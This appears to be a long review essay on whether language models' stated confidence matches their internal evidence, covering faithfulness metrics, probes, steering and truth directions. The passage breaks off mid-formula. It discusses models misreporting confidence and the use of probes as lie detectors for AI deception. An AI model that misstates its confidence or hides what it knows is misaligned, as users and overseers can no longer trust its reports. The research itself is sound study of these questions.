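Scoring a model's stated confidence against its right and wrong answers tests both whether its internal evidence tracks the truth and whether its stated confidence reflects that evidence. If the stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, the evidence may be weak, or it may be good but not reflected in the stated confidence. To tell which, researchers have to compare the stated confidence with an estimate of the internal evidence. Several groups did this in 2026, and most found a mismatch even when the model had no apparent reason to misstate anything.

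### Matching the world and matching oneself

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for a second standard, that a model's stated confidence should match its internal confidence, whether or not it is right. They call this faithful uncertainty, and other researchers call it faithful calibration.

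Their measure compares two numbers for each claim $A$ in a response. The first, $\text{conf}(A)$, is the model's internal confidence, which they estimate by asking the same question many times and counting the share of answers that don't contradict the claim. The second, $\text{dec}(A)$, is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone. In practice, another language model estimates it. For a response with $n$ claims,

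$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times and it answers "Canberra" six times and "Sydney" four times. Its internal confidence in Canberra is 0.6. If it writes "The capital is Canberra" and a reader would take that as 95% certain, the response's faithfulness is 1 − |0.95 − 0.6| = 0.65. If it writes that the capital is probably Canberra and a reader would take that as 60% certain, the faithfulness is 1.

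A wrong answer can also be faithful. A model that learned a falsehood and answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten has an internal confidence of 1, so the flat statement "The capital is Sydney" scores 0.95. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and think that only more knowledge can fix them. A model can also be well calibrated without being faithful. The earlier reporter gave every answer 60% confidence, whether it would repeat that answer every time or give it only once in five attempts.

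A simple average gives a misleadingly high faithfulness score to a model that is nearly always confident internally and always sounds certain, so researchers usually give each level of internal confidence equal weight. Current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on this version. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording ignores its confidence, which is correct for a model that always sounds certain. But a model that always sounded 50% sure would be off by only 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. Most current models therefore score lower than that model would, and even a score above 0.7 wouldn't prove that a model's wording follows its confidence.

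Yona and colleagues doubt that models will ever separate all their right answers from their wrong ones. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 would have to withhold so many doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% that it would lose 52% of its right ones. They argue that the second standard, matching stated confidence to internal confidence, should be easier to meet because the model already contains all the information it needs. That is true in principle, but it assumes that whatever produces the stated confidence can use the internal signal.

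### Ratings that hardly move

A small model's stated confidence often seems not to match its internal evidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a fairly extreme case. It tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on pictures degraded in 19 ways, such as by dimming or heavy compression. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In one low-light condition, it got 22% of the answers right and its stated confidence still averaged 0.87. Confidence taken from inside the model for the same predictions separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99. Each condition had only about 100 images, so the individual figures are rough, but the contrast is too large to be sampling error.

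*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same pattern in text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, they give a near-maximum rating more than 90% of the time, even though their token probabilities carry useful information about which answers are right. The paper calls this a readout failure. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), instructing a model to reflect its internal probabilities doesn't by itself make its stated confidence follow them, and changing the prompt's tone can raise stated confidence without making it more informative.

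A confidence rating that never changes is easy to recognise as useless. Larger models vary their ratings more, and whether those ratings are useful depends on what they vary with.

### Answer first, commit later

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, borrowed a design from experiments in which a rat chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a reward that may never come or gives up and starts again. How long the rat waits shows how confident it is in its choice.

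Each language model first answered a multiple-choice question. In a separate request, it was given the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Nothing up to this point mentioned a further decision. Finally, the model was given the question and answer again and chose either to commit to the answer, which would then go to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

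Kumaran ran this on Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, which answered without written reasoning. Each model was tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions converted to multiple choice with four options, and on the science and engineering parts of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, for eight combinations of model and test. He also recorded log-probability confidence, which is the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled using separate questions.

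Log-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with about 0.50 to 0.68 for the two kinds of stated confidence. On the MMLU-Pro questions, more than 98% of Gemma 4's numerical confidence ratings were 100.

The same ratings were much better at predicting whether the model would later commit. Kumaran measures the difference with the decision–truth gap:

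$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

If a model's rating is higher for a committed answer than for a withheld one 75% of the time, and higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 58% of the time, the gap is 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17. For ratings on the ten-step scale, the gap was positive in all eight combinations, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26 with a median of 0.13. For log-probability confidence, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 with a median of about 0.02.

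The wording of the final request affected how often models abstained but had little effect on the gap. The standard version warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe. When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, and the median gap across all eight combinations was 0.16.

These results fit an earlier study by Kumaran and others, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Across four models, stated confidence was worse than log-probability confidence at identifying right answers, but each helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

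### Does the residual analysis exclude the rival account?

A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose the model roughly estimates how likely its answer is to be right, reports that estimate, and later abstains whenever it is below some threshold. The rating would then predict whether the model abstains very well, because that decision comes directly from the estimate, but it would predict correctness less well, because the estimate is rough. Kumaran calls this Account 1. On Account 2, which he favours, stated confidence is the sum of the evidence that the answer is right and a separate readiness to commit that has nothing to do with correctness.

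To choose between the accounts, he used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence. He predicted each rating from it with a linear regression and kept the residual, the part of the rating that the regression didn't predict. He reasoned that if Account 1 were right, the residual would be measurement noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. If Account 2 were right, it would consist mostly of readiness to commit and would predict only abstention.

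The part of the ratings not shared with log-probability confidence predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49, no better than guessing. The reverse analysis removed from log-probability confidence whatever it shared with the ratings, and the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that the ratings contain a component tied to commitment and not to truth.

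The first step of this reasoning is flawed, because on Account 1 as Kumaran defines it, the model abstains when its *noisy* estimate is too low. Negative noise therefore makes an answer more likely to fall below the threshold, so the noise predicts abstention too. Mathematically, noise that enters the decision is the same as an independent readiness to commit. Suppose that half of the variation in stated confidence comes from evidence and half from noise, both normally distributed, and that the model withholds every answer whose rating is below the median. The noise alone then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 5/6 (about 0.83), but predicts correctness no better than chance. Kumaran takes this pattern as the signature of Account 2, and it is stronger here than in his results.

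The analysis does exclude a version of Account 1 in which the noise affects the rating but not the later decision. Noise could still affect both, even though the model rates and decides in separate requests. These models ran at a temperature of 0, where the same input gives essentially the same output, so noise would have to mean a stable misjudgement about a particular answer, for instance because a wrong option sounds familiar. Such a misjudgement could easily appear in both requests. The residual results also count against the idea that the ratings draw on good evidence that the log-probabilities miss, since the residual would then predict correctness.

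It is well established that the models' confidence ratings match their decisions better than they match the truth, but the reason is still unclear. The models may be reporting how ready they are to stand behind an answer, or they may misjudge whether it is right, then report and act on that misjudgment. Either way, the ratings leave out information about correctness that the models' own probabilities contain.

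### Inside the model after the answer

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before it saw any request to commit or abstain. He trained one probe to predict the later decision and another to predict whether the answer was right. The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness probe 0.66. Gemma 3 gave similar results, 0.95 and 0.64. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the Gemma 4 figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about the decision appeared after the model had an answer to evaluate.

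The decision probe's readings formed two clusters. The smaller one held 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. Something close to a yes-or-no decision seems to be present before the model is asked for one.

The two probes' directions in Gemma 4 were almost perpendicular. This is unsurprising, because the model abstained on 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones in this test, so its decision to abstain had very little to do with correctness. Kumaran counts the result as further evidence that commitment and correctness are separate, but a model acting on a poor estimate of correctness would also produce nearly perpendicular directions.

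In the last test, Kumaran steered Gemma 4 by adding a direction for stated confidence to its activations while it decided whether to commit to an answer. To find this direction, he subtracted the model's average activations over the 100 answers with the lowest ratings from its average over the 100 with the highest, then removed the part that overlapped with a similar direction for log-probability confidence. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often on 200 new questions. Steering toward high confidence reduced abstention only slightly, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstains anyway. Steering along the direction specific to log-probability confidence also changed the decision.

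Steering, unlike a correlation, shows that whatever makes stated confidence differ from log-probability confidence can influence what the model does. This doesn't settle the dispute between the two accounts, because a mistaken estimate of correctness should also influence the decision.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the mismatch by looking inside three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used the base version of each model and the version trained to follow instructions. The questions came from four datasets covering mathematics (MATH), academic subjects (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

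The researchers used three prompts: one for an answer only, one for only the model's confidence that it could answer correctly, and one for both. They trained a probe on activations under the answer-only prompt to predict accuracy, measured in some cases as the share of 50 attempts that the model got right. In the base version of Qwen, readings along a single direction correlated with that share at 0.80, although the prompt included nothing about confidence. A second probe, trained on activations under the confidence-only prompt, predicted the model's stated confidence.

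Miao and Ungar calculated the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was below 0.04 in every layer of this model. They conclude that a model represents how likely it is to be right separately from how confident it says it is, and that it does not use the first when it states the second.

A cosine near zero is weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. Any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. More importantly, two probes can use perpendicular directions and still give correlated readings if the activations along those directions tend to rise and fall together. The cosine also depends on how one computes the directions. When Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence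 cases, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine under the confidence-only prompt reached 0.26, a modest overlap.

With the second method, in which the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity between the two directions was negative in every layer and fell as low as −0.63. The activations associated with high stated confidence now pointed away from those associated with high accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. The figures come from the Qwen base model, and the extremes of 0.26 and −0.63 are from different layers, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Asking for a confidence rating together with the answer may therefore not measure the same thing as asking for it separately.

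Steering also changed stated confidence. Adding the confidence direction to Mistral's activations while it rated mathematics problems raised its average stated confidence from 65% to as high as 99%, and subtracting the direction lowered the average to 23%. In Miao and Ungar's two-stage correction, a probe first estimates from the activations how likely the model is to be right, and steering then moves the stated confidence toward that estimate. They found that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven without retraining the model or giving it new facts.

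### Lost information or a distorted scale?

A model's stated confidence can lose information from its internal evidence, or it can keep the answers in the same order and distort only the scale, as with the earlier reporter that gave 90% to right answers and 80% to wrong ones. AUROC and calibration error together show which has happened.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report both figures for models that predict news events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast. It reads a question and usually several news articles, reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe on its activations to predict whether each forecast would come true. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

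| Model and questions | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis, familiar type | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis, sports | – | – | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis, Al Jazeera news | – | 0.587 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, familiar type | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, familiar type | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

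On questions like those in the probe's training, Eternis's stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones exactly as well as the probe did. The only problem was that the stated probabilities were too high: forecasts given a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those given 0.75 came true 44% of the time. Someone who knew these rates could substitute them for the stated probabilities and do almost as well as with the probe.

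The probe's better calibration is also less impressive than it looks, because the probe learned its scale from tens of thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. A fair comparison would use known outcomes to rescale the stated confidence too. Sarfati and colleagues did this in a separate test on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. After rescaling, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143, but the probe was still better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

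The GLM models differ because their stated confidence was worse on both measures. Some of the probes' advantage in AUROC could have come from reasoning text that already contained the answer or a draft probability. When Sarfati and colleagues excluded such cases, the advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval just included zero. So GLM-4.5-Air's stated confidence did lose information that relabelling its scale can't restore.

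Results on unfamiliar questions are harder to interpret. On the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of Eternis's stated confidence fell to 0.587, not far above guessing. The researchers don't report an AUROC for the probe, only its calibration error, which is lower than that of the stated confidence but still high. We therefore can't tell whether the stated confidence failed to reflect good internal evidence or the model had less evidence about these events.

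As with the mixture of easy and hard items described earlier, a probe can seem to judge particular answers when it mostly detects which questions are hard. A probe that read Eternis's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned or answered, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. It had no answer to evaluate, so it must have been picking out questions that the model was likely to get right. One easy clue was whether the articles in the prompt contained the answer, since the model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when they did and on only 26% to 33% when they didn't. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe also read the activations before the model answered, so the same concern applies.

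### Models that reason before they answer

Most leading models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which complicates both sides of the comparison. Kumaran repeated his experiment on four such models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-oss-120B, with four tests of varying difficulty. The decision–truth gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16. But log-probability confidence was no longer a good reference, because a model that has finished reasoning usually gives its answer a probability near 1, however uncertain the reasoning was. In four of the seven combinations where he had both measures, stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence did.

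In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied the faithfulness formula to each step of the reasoning. They tested seven models on five datasets, from olympiad mathematics to legal questions. Models often sounded sure of reasoning that didn't lead to a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a larger one, answered 6% of questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, but its wording conveyed an average confidence of 68%.

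Training models to reason can also create the opposite mismatch, making them sound less confident than their internal evidence suggests. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B with one trained on two million long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, the confidence expressed in its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while one estimate of its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The trained model hesitated and corrected itself far more, apparently because it had picked up that style from the traces. Prompts telling models that they had good insight into their own confidence had helped models without reasoning, but made almost no difference to those with it.

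### The answer depends on the estimator

All of these findings rely on estimates of internal confidence, and the estimates disagree. Gani and colleagues applied three estimates to the same reasoning. The first, DeepConf, measures how concentrated the model's token probabilities are. The second, RCC, combines token probabilities with activations and carries doubt forward from earlier steps. The third has the model continue from a given step ten times and counts how many continuations agree with the original.

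For single steps, the rank correlation between the confidence a model expressed in words and the estimate of its internal confidence was 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with repeated sampling. Over whole chains of reasoning, it was 0.631 with DeepConf and only 0.104 with sampling. A researcher could therefore report that models' words follow their confidence fairly well or hardly at all, depending on whether they used DeepConf or sampling. The choice of estimate also changes which model looks more faithful. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored higher than QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, on two of the three estimates and lower on the other.

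The correlations are probably more trustworthy than the faithfulness scores. The faithfulness formula subtracts one number from another, which only makes sense if both are on the same scale, but DeepConf isn't a probability. Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. Dividing by 6 or 10 instead would change every faithfulness score but barely affect the order of the answers, and therefore the correlation.

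Stated confidence is uncertain too, because it is judged by how human readers understand a phrase. A model might use "perhaps" in its own way, and consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 datasets. They estimated each model's internal confidence by repeated sampling, then averaged it over the sentences where the model used a given hedging phrase. They then checked whether that average held for new sentences.

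The confidence that went with each phrase held reasonably steady within a dataset and less so between datasets. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases differed very little in the confidence that went with them, which made large errors less likely. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.27, so that model's choice of hedge is much less informative than whether it hedges.

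A mismatch is therefore most convincing when it appears with more than one estimate of internal confidence, or when the estimate is clearly better than the model's stated confidence at identifying right answers. The results for GLM-4.5-Air and for Kumaran's models without reasoning meet the second condition, but many of the faithfulness scores meet neither.

### Gaps without a motive

Where the mismatch is real, it counts as misreporting, but a motive is hard to find. The questions were about trivia, mathematics and the news, and no user had a preferred answer. According to the example prompts from the forecasting data, a Brier score will decide the model's reward, so an honest probability is its best strategy. Eternis still overstated its confidence, while the reasoning-trained Llama apparently understated it. Training may have rewarded sounding more or less confident, which could create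 a habit of misreporting without any aim to mislead.

One way to try to catch deception is to look for a gap between a model's internal evidence and what it says. If such gaps are common in ordinary answers, finding one is poor evidence of a lie. Suppose, using invented figures, that one answer in a hundred is deceptive and that a detector flags 90% of deceptive answers and 60% of ordinary ones. Only about 1.5% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. A detector that flagged every overconfident rating from a small model could easily do worse.

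In one use of the forecasting probes, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from Eternis's prompt and looked for changes in its forecast and its written reasoning. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Even in those 107 cases, the probe's reading usually moved in the same direction as the forecast. The model's stated confidence therefore followed the evidence, and only its explanation failed to reflect the article's influence. The researchers describe the probe as a lie detector, but this result doesn't support that description, because an explanation can omit an influence without being a lie. People also leave out influences on their judgement, often because they don't notice them.

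It is more informative to measure the gap between stated confidence and internal evidence twice on the same questions, first when the model has no reason to mislead and again after adding one. Both measurements must use the same estimator and format, because asking for the answer and the rating together instead of separately may change how they relate. If the model overstates its confidence by 23 points in both settings, the added reason has had no visible effect. If the overstatement grows from 23 points to 60, and only on answers where a false belief would serve the goal, bad readout doesn't explain the increase.

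## What do probes of internal states show about knowledge of the truth?

To run that comparison, researchers need an estimate of the model's evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. A probe can provide one. If two models give the same answers with the same confidence, a probe may be the only way to tell whether one registers the truth but disregards it in its answers while the other never registers it. But a probe is a trained classifier, so it can succeed either because the model registers the truth or because the wording of the statements or the training labels revealed the answer.

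### Building a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use what is now the usual method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They run 1,594 statements, half of them true, through a model; one example is "The city of Paris is in France". They record the activations at the final full stop, where they can reflect the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement at each of 32 layers.

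Let $h$ be the list for one statement at one layer, and $\mu$ the average list over the training statements. The probe is a set of weights $w$, and training adjusts them so that

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot (h - \mu)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a statement lies along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true. An even simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones.

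Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on 1,116 statements and tested it on the other 478. The test set is essential because a linear classifier with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 1,116 training labels perfectly, even if they are random. From layer 4 onward, the probes classified the test statements almost perfectly.

New statements on the same topic are still a weak test of a probe. Suppose the activations recorded only which country a statement mentions, and statements about France happened to be true more often than the rest. The probe would learn this from the labels and score above chance, even though nothing inside the model distinguished true statements from false ones. Testing on another topic largely removes this problem. A probe trained on statements about cities cannot have learned which drugs treat which diseases, so if it can also separate true medical statements from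 false ones, most of that distinction must come from the model.

### Searching without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that avoids labels altogether, called contrast-consistent search. It pairs each statement $s$ with its negation $\bar{s}$ and looks for a direction whose outputs behave as truth should. Exactly one of the two must be true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The search minimises

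$$\bigl[\,p(s) - (1 - p(\bar{s}))\,\bigr]^2 + \min\bigl(p(s),\, p(\bar{s})\bigr)^2$$

averaged over all the pairs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1, but the second term gives them a cost of 0.25. Before searching, the researchers subtract the average activations of each group, since otherwise the word "not" alone could separate the pairs.

The method needs no answer key, so labels can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. But other properties can satisfy the same conditions. If each text mentions that a character named Alice agrees with one of the two statements, Alice's opinion is as consistent as the truth. The formula also gives the same result if "true" and "false" swap places, so someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "true". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts the search as a standard linear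 algebra problem, but most recent work uses labels.

### What a probe can learn instead of truth

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled activations and reported that a model's internal state reveals when it is lying. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark combined probes with interventions and concluded that large enough models represent the truth of a statement along a line. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that two directions were needed, one for truth in general and one whose meaning reverses when a statement contains "not".

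Poulis and colleagues showed that much of this depends on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" got negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. For example, it classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. These layers probably represent whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth only when there is no "not". At layer 7, the general direction explained about 10% of the truth-related variation, and the direction that reverses explained 38%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated, and the probe also handled negation correctly.

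Even there, the direction was far from universal. Some statements required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, hardly better than guessing, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So the activations contained some information about whether the longer statements were true, but the first probe's direction didn't capture it. A probe trained on sums with two operations also didn't work on sums with three. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the directions considerably, and probes trained without the question often did worse when it was included.

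Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain both the successes and the failures by arguing that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, are more pessimistic, concluding that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance. Both papers count against the older hope that one direction could serve as a lie detector for every kind of statement.

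### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a probe classifies a statement as false and the model calls it true, it is tempting to say that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, were the first to set out the alternatives. They divided disagreements into three classes:

- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, but the probe is unsure.
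- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The quotation marks are theirs, because they don't claim that the model intends anything.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early and now obsolete models, on general yes-or-no questions, science exam questions and factual claims. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions, where the models' own answers were overconfident. On the yes-or-no and science questions, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Combining the answers with the probes often worked better than using either alone. On the science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, its probe 88.6% and a weighted average of the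 two 90.5%, so the probe didn't capture all the information behind the answers.

Only the factual claims produced many cases of "deception". On those claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time, about chance, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. Chance-level answers will contradict a fairly accurate probe on many items, whatever the reason the answers are at chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and suspect that a better one would have changed the results, especially on this dataset. GPT-J's answers resemble those of the indifferent reporter described earlier, but a prompt the model couldn't follow would produce the same pattern.

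The comparison was also uneven because the probes were trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it was 6.9% more accurate than the probe on science questions and 4.0% more accurate on factual claims, though the probe remained 1.7% ahead on the general questions. Some of the probes' original advantage therefore probably came from training on the task rather than from knowledge hidden in the models.

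### Recall that looks like truth

An early layer that registers whether Paris goes with France is responding to a learned association. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that probes of a model's answers also mostly detect such associations. They distinguish two kinds of hallucination. In an associated hallucination, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the model may be drawing on the same strong association that lets it say correctly that he studied there. In an unassociated hallucination, such as saying that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the model probably has no information about her and is writing a plausible city.

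To sort real errors into these groups, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete, each with one fact about a person or thing. They blocked the model's later computation from using the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

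The next table shows how well five signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, measured by AUROC. Three of the signals come from inside the model. The other two are the probability of the answer and the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
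| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views detect Llama's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, close to the best probe's 0.93, even though they contain no information about what the model computed. A probe could therefore succeed mostly by distinguishing famous subjects from obscure ones. On associated errors, page views and answer probability are useless, and the best probe reaches only 0.69.

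Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their dependence on the subject, which guarantees some of the similarity between these errors and correct answers. They acknowledge this, and found the same similarity when they disrupted other parts of the computation that the definition didn't use. A score of 0.69 could also reflect a weak truth signal, so we can't conclude that the activations contain only recall.

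It is less clear whether the models were misreporting, because they answered each question only once and nobody checked whether they could give the right answer under another prompt. If Llama has only learned to associate Obama with Chicago, the probe has no evidence for Honolulu to find, and the error is a mistake rather than misreporting. If Llama does have the right answer stored, its output contradicted that information and the probe failed to detect it. The low scores are consistent with both explanations. They do show that when a probe classifies an answer as true, this is weak evidence that the model has the facts right, particularly on well-known subjects. Among the most popular third of subjects, 14% of Llama's completions were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so about three in ten errors were of the kind that probes mostly miss. Among the least popular subjects,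 about one in a hundred errors were of that kind.

The same problem arose in training a model to decline questions. After training on 1,000 examples to refuse questions it would otherwise answer with an unassociated hallucination, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind, 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

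### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two outputs must classify every statement as true or false, including those the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, regard this as a basic flaw. They also object that researchers' labels describe what people know rather than what the model knows. If a model has never encountered the city of Bissau, labelling "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false trains the probe on a distinction the model may not make.

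Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third class, "neither". For this class, they wrote statements about invented places, drugs and words that no model could have seen, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained separate probes to detect true, false and neither, applied these to every token instead of only the last one, and combined the outputs into three probabilities. Across 16 models and three topics, two-way probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even after the researchers added a way to signal uncertainty. The three-way probe did better and transferred better to new topics.

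The directions for true and false were also not exact opposites, partly because of the added third class. If the three groups of activations formed an equilateral triangle, the directions that separate each group from the other two would meet at 120 degrees instead of 180. Even so, the finding means that unknown statements don't simply lie halfway between true and false ones, so a middling score on an ordinary truth probe is a poor sign of ignorance.

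In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used similar statements to test how much truth readings change when the definition of truth changes. In one test, they relabelled some "neither" statements as true, using either invented statements or fictional ones such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They then retrained the probe and counted how many genuinely true statements lost their "true" reading. In the other test, they put 100 of the relabelled statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was correct.

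Across 21 models, the probe readings changed for fewer than 2% of true statements about cities, fewer than 4% about medicines and fewer than 8% about word meanings. The models' answers changed far more often. For cities and word meanings, the median model stopped calling 49% to 67% of the statements true after reading invented claims, and 17% to 34% after reading fictional ones.

The experiment doesn't show that the models kept their evidence and changed only their reports. Retraining the probe doesn't affect the model's activations, but adding 100 strange sentences to the prompt can change them. To find out whether the evidence survived, the researchers would have to read the activations with those sentences in the prompt.

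### Separating a judgement from the word that expresses it

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, read a model's activations while varying the instructions for giving a verdict. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer. In the ordinary version, "Yes" meant that the answer was correct. In others, "No" meant correct, or they asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" The right judgement is the same in every version, but the word that expresses it changes.

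A probe trained on the ordinary version did much worse on the reversed ones. To repair it, Jang and colleagues took the activations for the same item under two instructions and subtracted one from the other. Whatever remained had to come from the instruction, since the item hadn't changed. Over many items, the differences fell mostly along a few directions, typically eight. If the columns of $E$ are these directions, then removing them from the probe's weights gives

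$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

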